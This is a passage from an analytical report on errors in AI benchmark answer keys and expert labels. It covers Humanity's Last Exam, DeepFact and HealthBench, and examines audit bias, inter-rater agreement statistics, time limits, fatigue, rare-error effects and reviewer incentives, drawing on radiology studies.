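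These percentages describe only the disputed labels, so a dataset's overall error rate also depends on how many of its labels were disputed. If a verifier disputed 10% of the labels and was right about 93% of them, at least 9.3% of all the labels would be wrong. If it disputed 30%, at least 27.9% would be. Both figures are minimums because nobody has checked the labels that the verifier agreed with.

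### The trouble with checking only disagreements

Leaving those agreements unexamined can inflate a verifier's score. In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 claims have wrong labels, and the verifier repeats the expert's mistake on 100 of them. It disagrees with the labels only on the other 50, and is right each time. An audit of those disagreements would correct all 50 labels and raise the verifier's score from 95% to 100%, although it is still wrong about 100 claims. A perfect verifier would score 90% on the corrected labels.

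An audit that examines only disputes with one system tends to shift the labels towards that system's answers. Each ruling in its favour adds a point to its score, but rulings against it don't lower the score. The verifier's 28 wins in 30 disputes are good evidence that ExpertQA contains wrong labels, but they reveal little about how accurate the verifier is on the rest of the dataset. To find that out, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of the items where the verifier and the label agree.

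The audits of Humanity's Last Exam are less exposed to this. Zhai and colleagues had specialists screen every item, whether or not the models agreed with the answer key, and FutureHouse set out to cover all the text-only questions in its two subjects. But both audits used some evidence from AI systems, and an expert who sees that several models reached the same answer may defer to them. The blinding in the ExpertQA check is better protection because the experts don't know which verdict is supposed to be correct.

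Auditors also make mistakes, and no one has measured how many. The ruling on speculative acceptance rates is open to question, and so was the DeepFact verifier's confident verdict that the ADHD claim is false. Hiding questions with known answers among those under review would show how often an audit team rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. Without such a check, the 29% and 26% figures show only how often particular auditors objected.

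Several of the auditors had a commercial or professional interest in the outcome. FutureHouse develops the agent that searched for contradictions, Huang and colleagues were presenting a new verifier, and Alibaba sells models that compete on the exam. A high error count makes the agent and the verifier look more useful, and makes the models' past scores look unfairly low. The exam's makers have the opposite interest. Alibaba's corrections did not obviously favour its own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points on the corrected exam, less than GPT-5.2 (10.0) or DeepSeek. The study gives DeepSeek's gain as 11.50 in its table but 10.79 in its text.

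FutureHouse estimated a higher error rate than the exam's makers did, as their interests would predict. Epoch AI's report of errors in 42% of FrontierMath is harder to attribute to self-interest than a rival's figure would be, because FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own product.

### How much room is left on the exam

When the exam appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 8%, and errors in the answer key hardly mattered. They matter now because scores are much higher. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched a wrong answer in the key would score 100% minus the share of faulty questions. The next table compares that ceiling with the 74.2%. It applies each estimate of the faulty share to the whole exam, even where the estimate comes from checking only part of it.

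| Estimate of faulty items | Ceiling | Room above 74.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' expert disagreement, all subjects: 15.4% | 84.6% | 10.4 points |
| Makers' expert disagreement, biology, chemistry and health: 18% | 82% | 7.8 points |
| Altered problems or answers, from Zhai and colleagues: 26% | 74% | None |
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology: 29% | 71% | None |

A score above the ceiling is impossible on these assumptions, so either the two lower rows overstate the problem or the model sometimes matches a faulty key. The obvious explanation for the 26% row is that Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original answer on 20% of the items that Zhai and colleagues later altered, presumably because many of the changes only tidied the wording. If a perfect model did the same, its ceiling would be about 79%, which leaves room for about five more points. The 29% row most likely overstates the problem because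 chemistry and biology have worse labels than the average subject.

The high score can therefore serve as a rough audit. When a question calls for a written answer, a model rarely matches a wrong answer key by chance. If Claude Fable 5.2 matched 74.2% of the keys, at most about 26% of them can be wrong, unless the model has learned the mistakes in the keys. It may have learned them, because copies of the questions and answers circulate online. Training data may include these copies, and a model may also find them while searching during the test if its developer doesn't block them.

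If the expert estimates are about right, the room left for improvement is probably between five and ten points, and more for models that score lower. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists the earlier Claude Fable 5 first for the exam, with 55.5%. At that level, a gain of several points still means that a model has answered more hard questions correctly, but near the ceiling it could equally mean that the model has become better at reproducing errors in the answer key. Grading adds a little more uncertainty, because an AI model is usually used to check written answers against the key.

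The makers of HLE have responded with a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, which models answer without tools. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026), the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on it. By the same reasoning as before, up to 32% of the answer keys could in principle be wrong, so the score alone doesn't show that the new set has fewer errors than the old one. With 1,000 questions, the score also has a margin of error of about three percentage points from chance alone.

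A high score on GPQA Diamond limits how many of its answer keys can be wrong. The leading model scored 95.45%, missing about nine of the 198 questions, so at most about nine keys can be wrong, apart from any wrong keys the model matched by guessing or by having learned them. Guessing is easier than on Humanity's Last Exam because each question has only four options, and learning the keys is easier because the questions have been public since 2023. The questions were also selected partly for quality, which helps offset the errors that build up when questions are selected because models fail them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. By then, one or two wrong keys could decide which of the leading models ranked first.

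## How often experts agree with each other and with themselves

Researchers who can't audit a whole dataset can still measure how often its experts agree. Published agreement rates range from 55% to almost 100%. They vary partly because the items differ and partly because researchers count agreement differently, so the figures need some conversion before they can be compared.

### Fact-checkers on political claims

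The task closest to DeepFact's is in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI answers about politics and current events. *NewsBench* used two tiers of experts. The upper tier consisted of senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders. The lower tier consisted of subject specialists, and those with fact-checking experience wrote the standard for factual claims and did the labelling.

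An AI model split each answer into single claims. At least two specialists then checked each claim against outside sources, knowing the original question, the full answer and its date. If they disagreed, a senior expert chose the gold label.

The specialists were to label a claim false if evidence clearly contradicted it and true otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous or open to legitimate dispute. This is nearly the reverse of the DeepFact rule, under which a sentence is unsupported if any part lacks support. A claim that nobody can confirm or refute would therefore get opposite labels in the two projects, even from experts who agreed completely about the evidence.

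Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between specialists was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51) on about 300 test claims, 20% of which were unsupported. If the specialists marked about 20% of the claims false, two of them would have given the same verdict on roughly 80% of claims, mostly because both passed the claim. When one specialist marked a claim false, a second would have agreed only about half the time.

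Because the specialists also recorded their reasoning, Wilde and colleagues could see why the specialists disagreed. They usually agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two specialists could read the same speeches and disagree about whether enough states had said this to count as "most".

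Some of the specialists' verdicts also look doubtful. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had rated true and the project's AI verifier had rated false. In 60% of them, the verifier was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous. For example, the specialists had rated as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% combines mistakes with debatable cases and covers only claims that the verifier disputed, so it is not an error rate.

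### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, tests AI replies to 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). For 34 of the criteria, physicians also judged whether particular replies met them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly all the cases had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of them.

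The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. At that rate, a 22.5% disagreement rate corresponds to an alpha of about 0.37, almost the same as in NewsBench. When one physician said that a reply failed a criterion, a second would again have agreed only about half the time.

The disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh or lenient graders. The identity of the physician explained just 2.4% of the variation in labels, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty did not disagree less, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded.

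The paper attributes 81.8% of the variation to individual cases and describes it as noise in the physicians' judgment, which overstates the noise. Its statistical model had no separate term for the reply being graded, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad replies, on which the physicians agreed.

### Experts choosing the better piece of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate. Graders from the relevant occupation saw a request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by an AI system and one by a professional, and said which was better or called a tie. Three graders judged each AI output. Across 208 tasks, graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, where one grader declaring a tie and the other picking a winner counted as half an agreement.

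*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used expert preferences to test ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that uses a language model to score long reports on computer science questions. Five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, ranked three reports at a time. This produced 600 pairs of reports that two experts had compared, and the two experts agreed on 55.0% of them.

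The gap between 70.8% and 55.0% probably comes mostly from the treatment of ties. Hwang and colleagues gave no credit when only one expert declared a tie. They report that half credit would raise their figure to 82.9%, but that is impossible, because half credit on every disagreement would raise 55.0% only to 77.5%. If they actually gave full credit to reach 82.9%, then only one expert declared a tie in 27.9% of pairs. In that case, the computer scientists would agree about 69% of the time under GDPval's half-credit rule, and they would have picked opposite winners in only 17% of pairs.

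Both studies also found that experts agree more when the work they are comparing is easier to tell apart. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest AI systems, whose work was easy to distinguish from a professional's. When Hwang and colleagues narrowed their six systems to a strong, a middling and a weak one, agreement rose substantially. As AI systems improve and become more alike, the same experts will therefore tend to agree less, even if their judgment is no worse.

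### The four results on one scale

The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures. For the two preference studies, its values are upper limits because they use the lowest agreement that chance could produce, which is 50% under GDPval's scoring and 33% under the stricter rule.

| Study | Experts and items | Published figure | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
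| Wilde and colleagues | At least two specialists per claim, about 300 claims | Alpha of 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, 29,511 cases | Split on 22.5% of cases | About 0.37 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Three graders per output, 208 tasks | 70.8%, half credit for ties | At most 0.42 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Five experts, 600 pairs | 55.0%, no credit for one-sided ties | At most 0.33 |

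The four studies have similar levels of agreement after correction for chance, although their raw agreement ranges from 55% to about 80%. Their experts may still differ in accuracy, because chance-corrected figures depend heavily on the mix of labels.

Agreement scores depend heavily on how they correct for chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from peer reviews were correct, and agreed on 85.8%. Kappa for these judgments is 0.28, which is "fair" on a common scale, while another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is 0.82, or "almost perfect". The scores differ because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. If 80% of labels are "supported", chance agreement is about 68% under kappa and alpha but 32% under AC1. The NewsBench specialists would score about 0.71 on AC1 instead of 0.39.

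Both statistics are correct, but AC1 can be high even when experts disagree on the cases that matter most for finding errors. The published figures imply that when one scientist judged a comment incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

### When experts do agree

Experts almost always agree when a question requires no interpretation. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks, using criteria such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance or a required field is present. Pairs of human experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time.

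Annotators also seem to agree more when the evidence is fixed in advance. For *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians judged whether a patient's health record supported statements about that patient. For AI-written summaries, they agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences. For summaries written by people, they agreed on 73.3% and 66.6%. Whole sentences give annotators more to disagree about, which is a disadvantage of the sentence-level verdicts in DeepFact.

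Better instructions can raise agreement, though not on every task. NewsBench's experts also sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and refining the guidelines raised alpha on that task from 0.74 to 0.82. The guidelines for factual claims were refined in a similar way, but alpha on that task still ended at 0.39.

### Repeating one's own verdict

Huang and colleagues found that specialists were 92.7% self-consistent after about a month, with all the AI agents' verdicts and rationales in view. This figure is for ordinary claims, not the known-answer items that measured accuracy. The specialists had already worked through this material over several rounds, so the result mainly shows that people usually reach the same conclusion when they see the same evidence again. A flawed rationale that persuaded a specialist the first time could have persuaded them again.

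Even a cleaner test of self-consistency would show little about accuracy. When a person gives the same claim two different verdicts, at least one is wrong, so specialists who repeat their verdict on 92.7% of claims can be right at most about 96% of the time across both occasions. Their accuracy could also be far lower. If there were two possible labels and the specialists were wrong both times on every claim they labelled consistently, they would be right less than 4% of the time.

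Low self-consistency is more informative. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-examined a biopsy they had already diagnosed repeated a diagnosis of invasive cancer 92% of the time, but a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time. By the same reasoning, their average accuracy on the atypia cases was at most 76.5%. Different pathologists agree on only 48% of atypia cases, according to a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, so a pathologist seems to disagree with their own earlier diagnosis almost as often as with a colleague's.

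Stability still matters when experts express preferences, where there may be no correct answer to compare them with. *SciArena* (2025), a platform on which researchers choose between AI answers to scientific questions, had annotators repeat earlier judgments after at least two weeks. It found their preferences stable and concluded that momentary bias had not driven them. That conclusion is reasonable, but the stability doesn't show that the preferences were right.

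### Disagreement as error

Researchers differ over what to do when careful experts disagree. Some think that at least one of the experts has made a mistake, and that the dataset should contain a single, checked label.

This view is strongest for claims with a definite answer. Suppose ten specialists judged the DeepFact sentence about soil bacteria in which the researchers had swapped two citations, and four of them passed it. There is no doubt about which team wrote which paper, so recording the sentence as "60% unsupported" would measure how easy the swap is to miss. The atypia results also support this view, because a pathologist who gives one biopsy two diagnoses is probably not expressing two considered positions.

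Experts can also resolve many disagreements by talking. In the project that Thomas and colleagues cite, two experts labelled each item separately and then compared their reasons, and kappa rose sharply after the discussion. If most of their disagreements had been matters of principle, more should have survived. But some experts may have given way without being persuaded, so the rise doesn't prove that the final labels were right.

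### Disagreement as information

On the other view, disagreement can reflect real uncertainty or a vague question, and a single label throws that information away. Supporters would instead record the spread of labels, for example that seven out of ten experts accepted a claim. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a benchmark could then distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with the minority. They also note that most research in this tradition concerns subjective tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, so its conclusions may not apply to factual claims.

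In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 law exam answers. All 29 largely agreed where the regulations prescribed how to grade (alpha of 0.75). Where the regulations left the quality of reasoning to the examiner, the three examiners split two to one between coherent readings of the task, and the AI judges overwhelmingly sided with the majority. Labeling by majority vote would treat the third examiner as mistaken, and choosing an AI judge for its agreement with the panel would also favor the majority's reading.

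The computer scientists in the ScholarQA-CS2 study also seem to have had lasting differences. One expert's rankings followed the reports' relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. When experts reviewed disagreements with the AI judge about reports on their own research questions, they called the difference subjective more often than they adopted the judge's answer.

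HealthBench allows a partial test of this view, because a separate group process had tagged its conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% of those where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Vague questions therefore seem to cause disagreement. Unsettled medicine did not in this case, probably because the physicians were judging replies, and two physicians can easily agree that a reply was right to admit doubt. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other causes.

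### Which claims call for which treatment

Claims about a number, a date or the content of a cited paper fit the first view. When experts disagree about such a claim, they can look at the source together, and a single label is then appropriate.

Claims with vague or incomplete wording fit the second. Huang and colleagues found several in Factcheck-Bench. One was that China's Olympic success had been "remarkable" since the 1980s, which depends on what counts as remarkable. Another was that Lawson was first established in 1975, which is true of the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. It is best to rewrite such claims before anyone labels them. If they have to stay as an AI system wrote them, it is more accurate to report the spread of labels than a single verdict.

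When experts differ mainly in strictness, as in NewsBench, two labels per item may be enough. Thomas and colleagues describe a project on toxic messages that gave each text a strict label and a lenient one. If a dataset of claims did the same, developers could see whether a verifier was misreading the evidence or applying a stricter standard than the senior expert who settled the dispute.

When experts agree that the evidence on a scientific question is unsettled, as it is for the long-term risks of ADHD medication, *inconclusive* is a good single label. If they could choose only "true" or "false", the same experts might choose different labels even though they agree about the literature. Reporting the spread of labels is useful when experts have read the same studies but weigh them differently.

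Two labels per claim are too few to show how expert opinion is spread. Any disagreement between two experts is a one-to-one tie, whether one of them misread a table or both applied defensible standards. The labels alone don't show which happened, so researchers also need the experts' written reasons.

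## How time limits affect expert labels

Experts need time to find evidence and write down their reasons. In DeepFact's pilot, Huang and colleagues found that checking one hard claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered across technical sources. They also found that a single report could contain hundreds of claims. Experts who label or review items for AI projects often have only minutes for each.

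### Hours needed and minutes allowed

The DeepFact project took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds (calculated here from the published totals). Specialists worked alone in the first round, which took 65.5% of the expert time on the test set. If the same share applies to the other claims, each first verdict took about 17 minutes on average.

At an average of 17 minutes per claim, few claims could have received hours of checking. If one claim in ten took two hours, the other nine would have averaged just over five minutes each. Even at that rate, a specialist would need 85 hours to check a report with 300 claims, so Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 claims from each report.

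Commercial raters can have far less time. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's interview with a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models. Her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words. That is 36 seconds per sentence if sentences average 20 words. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites Bloomberg reporting that contractors who checked answers from Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had three minutes per task. Google warned them in its instructions that an answer might misrepresent its source or add to it. These are workers' accounts of how little time they had, and they don't measure how accurate the raters were.

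### What a five-minute review can certify

The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees and worked in their own fields. Their instructions, reproduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), estimated three to five minutes per question. Reviewers were to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but they could skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

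First-round reviewers scored questions from 0 to 5, mainly on difficulty, level and originality. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose "Unsure" instead. A question could therefore get a top score without anyone having confirmed its answer. Second-round reviewers also read the earlier feedback, but they again scored questions mainly on difficulty and suitability.

In five minutes, a specialist can judge whether a question is clear, has a single answer and needs graduate-level knowledge. They can also spot some surface mistakes, such as the negative value in the exciton question for a quantity that has to be positive. They are much less likely to notice that the protein and lipid masses in the chemistry question can't add up to the stated total, because that takes a calculation. If an answer depends on unpublished laboratory work, even an afternoon may not be enough to check it.

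The rule is understandable because about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. One four-minute review of each would have taken about 870 hours. One hour-long review of each would have taken 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. After releasing the exam, Phan and colleagues recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full and invited the public to report errors. Those checks could test the answers themselves, but they covered only the sampled or reported questions.

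Readers learn little from a statement that experts reviewed every item unless they also know what the experts had to decide and how much time they had.

### Experiments on speed

Huang and colleagues didn't vary how much time specialists had, so their experiment can't show how much more accurate the labels would have been with an hour per claim. The most direct evidence on speed comes from radiology, but claim checking is a different task because checkers first have to find the right document, while radiologists search an image in front of them.

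In an experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 similar scans twice as fast. They made six major misses in the 60 normal readings (10%) and 16 in the 60 fast ones (about 27%). If the readings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 3 to 30 percentage points. One of the five did not miss more at the higher speed.

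This experiment shows the harm from halving experts' usual time, but not the benefit from doubling it, which may be small. In laboratory tests with chest X-rays, radiologists missed more cancers with one second to look than with four, but four seconds worked about as well as unlimited time. They sometimes missed subtle cancers however long they looked. Claim checkers may reach a similar plateau, though much later, because extra time doesn't help a specialist who keeps searching with the wrong terms.

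Records of ordinary work show no clear link between speed and error. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist in London, of 57 scans on which colleagues had missed something. Lazic compared each with a scan of the same type that the same person had read correctly at about the same time of day. The CT scans with misses took an average of 25.8 minutes to read, and the CT scans read correctly took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The sample was small, and the CT data are compatible with a true average difference anywhere from about eight minutes less to ten minutes more on the scans with misses.

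The two results are compatible because the experiment forced people to hurry, whereas Lazic's colleagues chose their own pace and may have spent longer on difficult scans, which were also easier to get wrong.

### Why slow labels are not always careful ones

The same problem affects any attempt to judge labels by how long they took. Suppose a careful expert spends 10 minutes on each easy claim and gets 97% right, and an hour on each hard claim and gets 65% right. A hurried colleague spends half as long on each and gets 90% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones right. If both label equal numbers of easy and hard claims, the labels that took 10 minutes or less are 93.5% accurate, and those that took half an hour or more are 57.5% accurate. Someone who saw only the times and the results might conclude that speed improves accuracy, even though hurrying reduced accuracy on both easy and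 hard claims.

Slowness can also mean that the expert doesn't know the topic well enough. In DeepFact's pilot, specialists whose field was slightly outside the topic took much longer and made more errors. Discarding the fastest labels could therefore remove many correct verdicts on easy claims and keep slow, uncertain ones.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recorded the time between labels as three people judged the sentiment of tweets. The median time fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under nine by the sixth batch. Times were nearly identical for tweets on which all three agreed and tweets on which they disagreed, and the paper concludes that speed and quality changed independently.

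But that study measured quality by agreement, which can stay high while accuracy falls. Each of the three annotators also gave the same label to more and more tweets in a row as the work went on. They may have met runs of similar tweets or slipped into a habit. Judging a tweet takes seconds and requires no sources, so getting faster with practice is probably safer there than in claim checking.

A better test of how time limits affect claim-checking would randomly assign the limits and give specialists claims whose answers are already known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 verdicts at each of two limits, even if all the verdicts were independent. If the limits were 17 and 34 minutes and the experts used all their time, this would take about 300 expert-hours, or three quarters of the time that went into DeepFact.

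### Stopping at the first source

An expert in a hurry may stop at the first source that seems to support a claim, as the DeepFact verifier did with the sentence about training models to grade long texts. Under the DeepFact rules, stopping early does more harm when a source seems to support a claim than when it refutes one. A specialist who finds a reliable refutation of one part can often stop, because one false part settles the verdict. But to label a sentence *supported*, the specialist has to check every part and consider whether an equally credible source disagrees, so stopping at the first supporting source lets false claims through. A specialist who gives up before finding any support makes the opposite mistake and faults a true claim.

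Radiologists have studied a related habit called satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality fails to look for others. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that this habit accounted for 22% of 1,269 errors discussed at a US Army medical centre's case conferences over eight years. The people who classified the errors had to infer the causes afterwards, and hospitals don't choose conference cases at random.

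Controlled studies confirm that a first finding affects what readers report next, but not always because they stop looking. Berbaum, Krupinski and Schartz found in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* that, in older data on chest X-rays, a first finding made readers less accurate at detecting other abnormalities and more reluctant to report them. The paper concluded that the effect had since changed, for unclear reasons. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (2016), readers worked through a spoken checklist, yet adding nodules to the images still made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. Listing every number, date and name in a claim might help a specialist organise the work, but this result suggests that it wouldn't guarantee a fair check of each one.

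The comparison is imperfect because the radiologist stops after finding a problem, while the claim checker stops after finding apparent support. These studies suggest that claim checkers may also stop early, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Checking the topic and missing the qualifier

A source can also be about the right subject without supporting the claim. An expert can see in a few seconds that a paper is about CHEK2 and breast cancer, but has to read more closely to notice that its main finding covers only common variants.

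Huang and colleagues measured something similar in AI systems. The agent GPT-Researcher accepted 98.9% of the supported claims in their test set, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. They say general research agents show this pattern because they accept sources that only loosely match the topic. VeriScore, which relies on short search extracts, accepted 37% of the supported claims, and they say such tools often default to *unsupported* when a search fails.

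These figures don't show how often people make the same mistakes. Some of the errors planted for the specialists involved dropped qualifiers or overgeneralisation, so a first step would be to compare how often they caught those with how often they caught wrong numbers. The comparison would work best if the errors were otherwise equally hard to find.

### Fading attention

Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session and the report went on. They give no figures for the decline. For the main study, they built software that let specialists save their work, resume later and jump from a claim to its place in the report, partly to prevent errors caused by fatigue.

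In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unstated, in tweets about politics. All five said that both their capacity to annotate and the quality of their work dropped significantly after two hours. These are self-reports, so they don't measure the annotators' errors.

Those annotators had each planned to label the whole dataset, but most could not finish before the deadline. So for some batches, the two fastest only judged interpretations that others had already written. These validators agreed with the original annotators more often than the original annotators agreed with each other, because choosing from a list is easier than writing an interpretation. A deadline can therefore raise agreement by making the labels less independent.

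The evidence on fatigue again comes from radiology, and it is mixed. In almost three million cases from a remote scan-reading service, errors were most frequent about nine hours into a shift. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, which covers 8,338 emergency reports, found no significant difference between day and night. Reviewers corrected 25.1% of daytime reports and 21.9% of nighttime reports, and 10 of the 14 junior radiologists had fewer corrections at night. Time of day is a poor measure of hours already worked, though, and the cases that arrive at night may differ from those that arrive by day.

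Chew and colleagues classify fatigue as temporary noise, which a majority vote can average out. This works only if the experts get tired on different claims. If three specialists all read a report in the same order, they will all be tired by the last pages and will miss some of the same errors there. Giving each person the claims in a different order would help, but it would make the report harder to follow.

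Hidden items with known answers could directly measure the decline in experts' accuracy as they work. DeepFact's 143 items would allow only a rough test, because with about 48 items in each of the first and last thirds of the work, accuracy would have to fall by about 20 points to be distinguishable from chance variation.

### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

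Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists. The added cases raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. The last row of the table is calculated from the published error rates.

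| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy if these rates applied where 1% have cancer | 80% | 73% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were visible to experts who expected cancer, since all six radiologists found them in the test session. The radiologists knew then that they were in a study, which could have affected the result. But Evans and colleagues argue that people are, if anything, more motivated when they believe a real patient depends on them.

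The table also shows why experts may slip into this habit. When cancer is rare, a reader who flags fewer cases is right more often overall, while missing more of the cancers. The difference in healthy cases flagged was not statistically significant, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. An expert who labels claims from a mostly sound report can likewise improve their overall accuracy by becoming less suspicious, but this makes their labels less useful for finding errors.

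The DeepFact specialists worked under conditions closer to those of the test session. About 41% of the claims in their test set were unsupported, counting both planted and natural errors. They missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. If rarity affects claim checkers as it affects radiologists, they would miss a larger share of errors in a report where only one claim in 20 was wrong. Known-answer items may therefore change the behaviour they are meant to measure, because adding many false claims keeps people alert.

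The effect might not apply as clearly to fact-checking. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became less willing to report fractures when fractures were rare, but practitioners from other fields became more willing. Reading a sentence and searching for evidence is also less visual than any of these tasks. Researchers could test the effect by giving specialists the same planted errors among many true claims and then among few.

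### Pay, hidden checks and prizes

Payment can add time pressure even without a deadline. If specialists receive the same fee for every claim, they earn 24 times as much per hour on claims that take five minutes as on claims that take two hours. This gives them a financial reason to rush hard claims, which most need an expert. Hourly pay removes that reason, but the employer then needs another way to tell careful work from slow work.

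The DeepFact specialists got 39% of the known-answer items wrong even though their full payment depended on passing these hidden tests. All of them were paid this way, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without the tests.

Hidden checks can also be unfair to individuals. Each specialist saw only about 29 of the known-answer items, so if the pass mark were 60%, someone whose true accuracy was 70% would fail by chance about one time in eight. Because 84% of DeepFact's known-answer items were false, an annotator who guessed this could improve their chance of payment by marking every doubtful sentence as false. A more even mix would also reward annotators for recognising true claims.

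Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Once the AI models had failed a question, its contributor had little to gain from rechecking the answer, because finding an error would put the prize and co-authorship at risk.

Other features of the contest encouraged care. Contributors had to supply a detailed solution and attach their name and institution, and the organisers awarded the prizes for quality as well as difficulty. A researcher might well care more about their reputation than about $500. Withholding part of each prize until an independent expert had solved the question would give contributors a stronger reason to check their answers, but it would require the hours of expert work that the five-minute rule was meant to save.

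## Why a second and third expert are seldom used

The obvious way to check an expert's label is to have another expert redo the work, but few projects pay for that on every item. Huang and colleagues note that recent benchmarks typically rely on one or two experts per example. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) describes two collections of medical answers, MedExpert and MedVAL, in which most answers have a single annotator and only a small number have several, which lets researchers measure agreement.

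### What extra reviewers change

Phan and colleagues asked several experts to review biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and let each question's writer reply to objections. Afterwards, the experts still disputed the official answer to about 18% of the questions. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%. More than a quarter of those flags were therefore dropped after the other reviewers and the question's writer gave their views. In several cases, confirming the answer required a decades-old paper or a basic concept that one reviewer knew of and the others had missed.

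Both percentages come from the same review and reflect two ways of counting the same objections. Phan and colleagues call the one-dissenter rule a single-reviewer method, but one person working alone would probably have flagged fewer than 25%, because each additional reviewer adds another chance of a mistaken objection. For example, if each reviewer wrongly faults 4% of sound answers, at least one of three will fault about 12% of them. The lower figure may also be wrong, because question writers have a reason to defend their own questions and a reviewer may defer to someone who seems to know more.

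The counting rule helps explain the dispute with FutureHouse, whose audit found that the literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. Phan and colleagues consider the one-dissenter rule close to FutureHouse's method. Under that rule, the two estimates differ by four points instead of 11, and four points is about FutureHouse's margin of error.

Systematic reviewing provides better evidence because researchers have directly compared one reviewer with two. A systematic review gathers every study on a question, and its first step is to read thousands of abstracts and discard the irrelevant ones. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues trained 280 volunteers from 60 countries, then randomly assigned each of them 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. The researchers checked the volunteers'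 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts against two published reviews.

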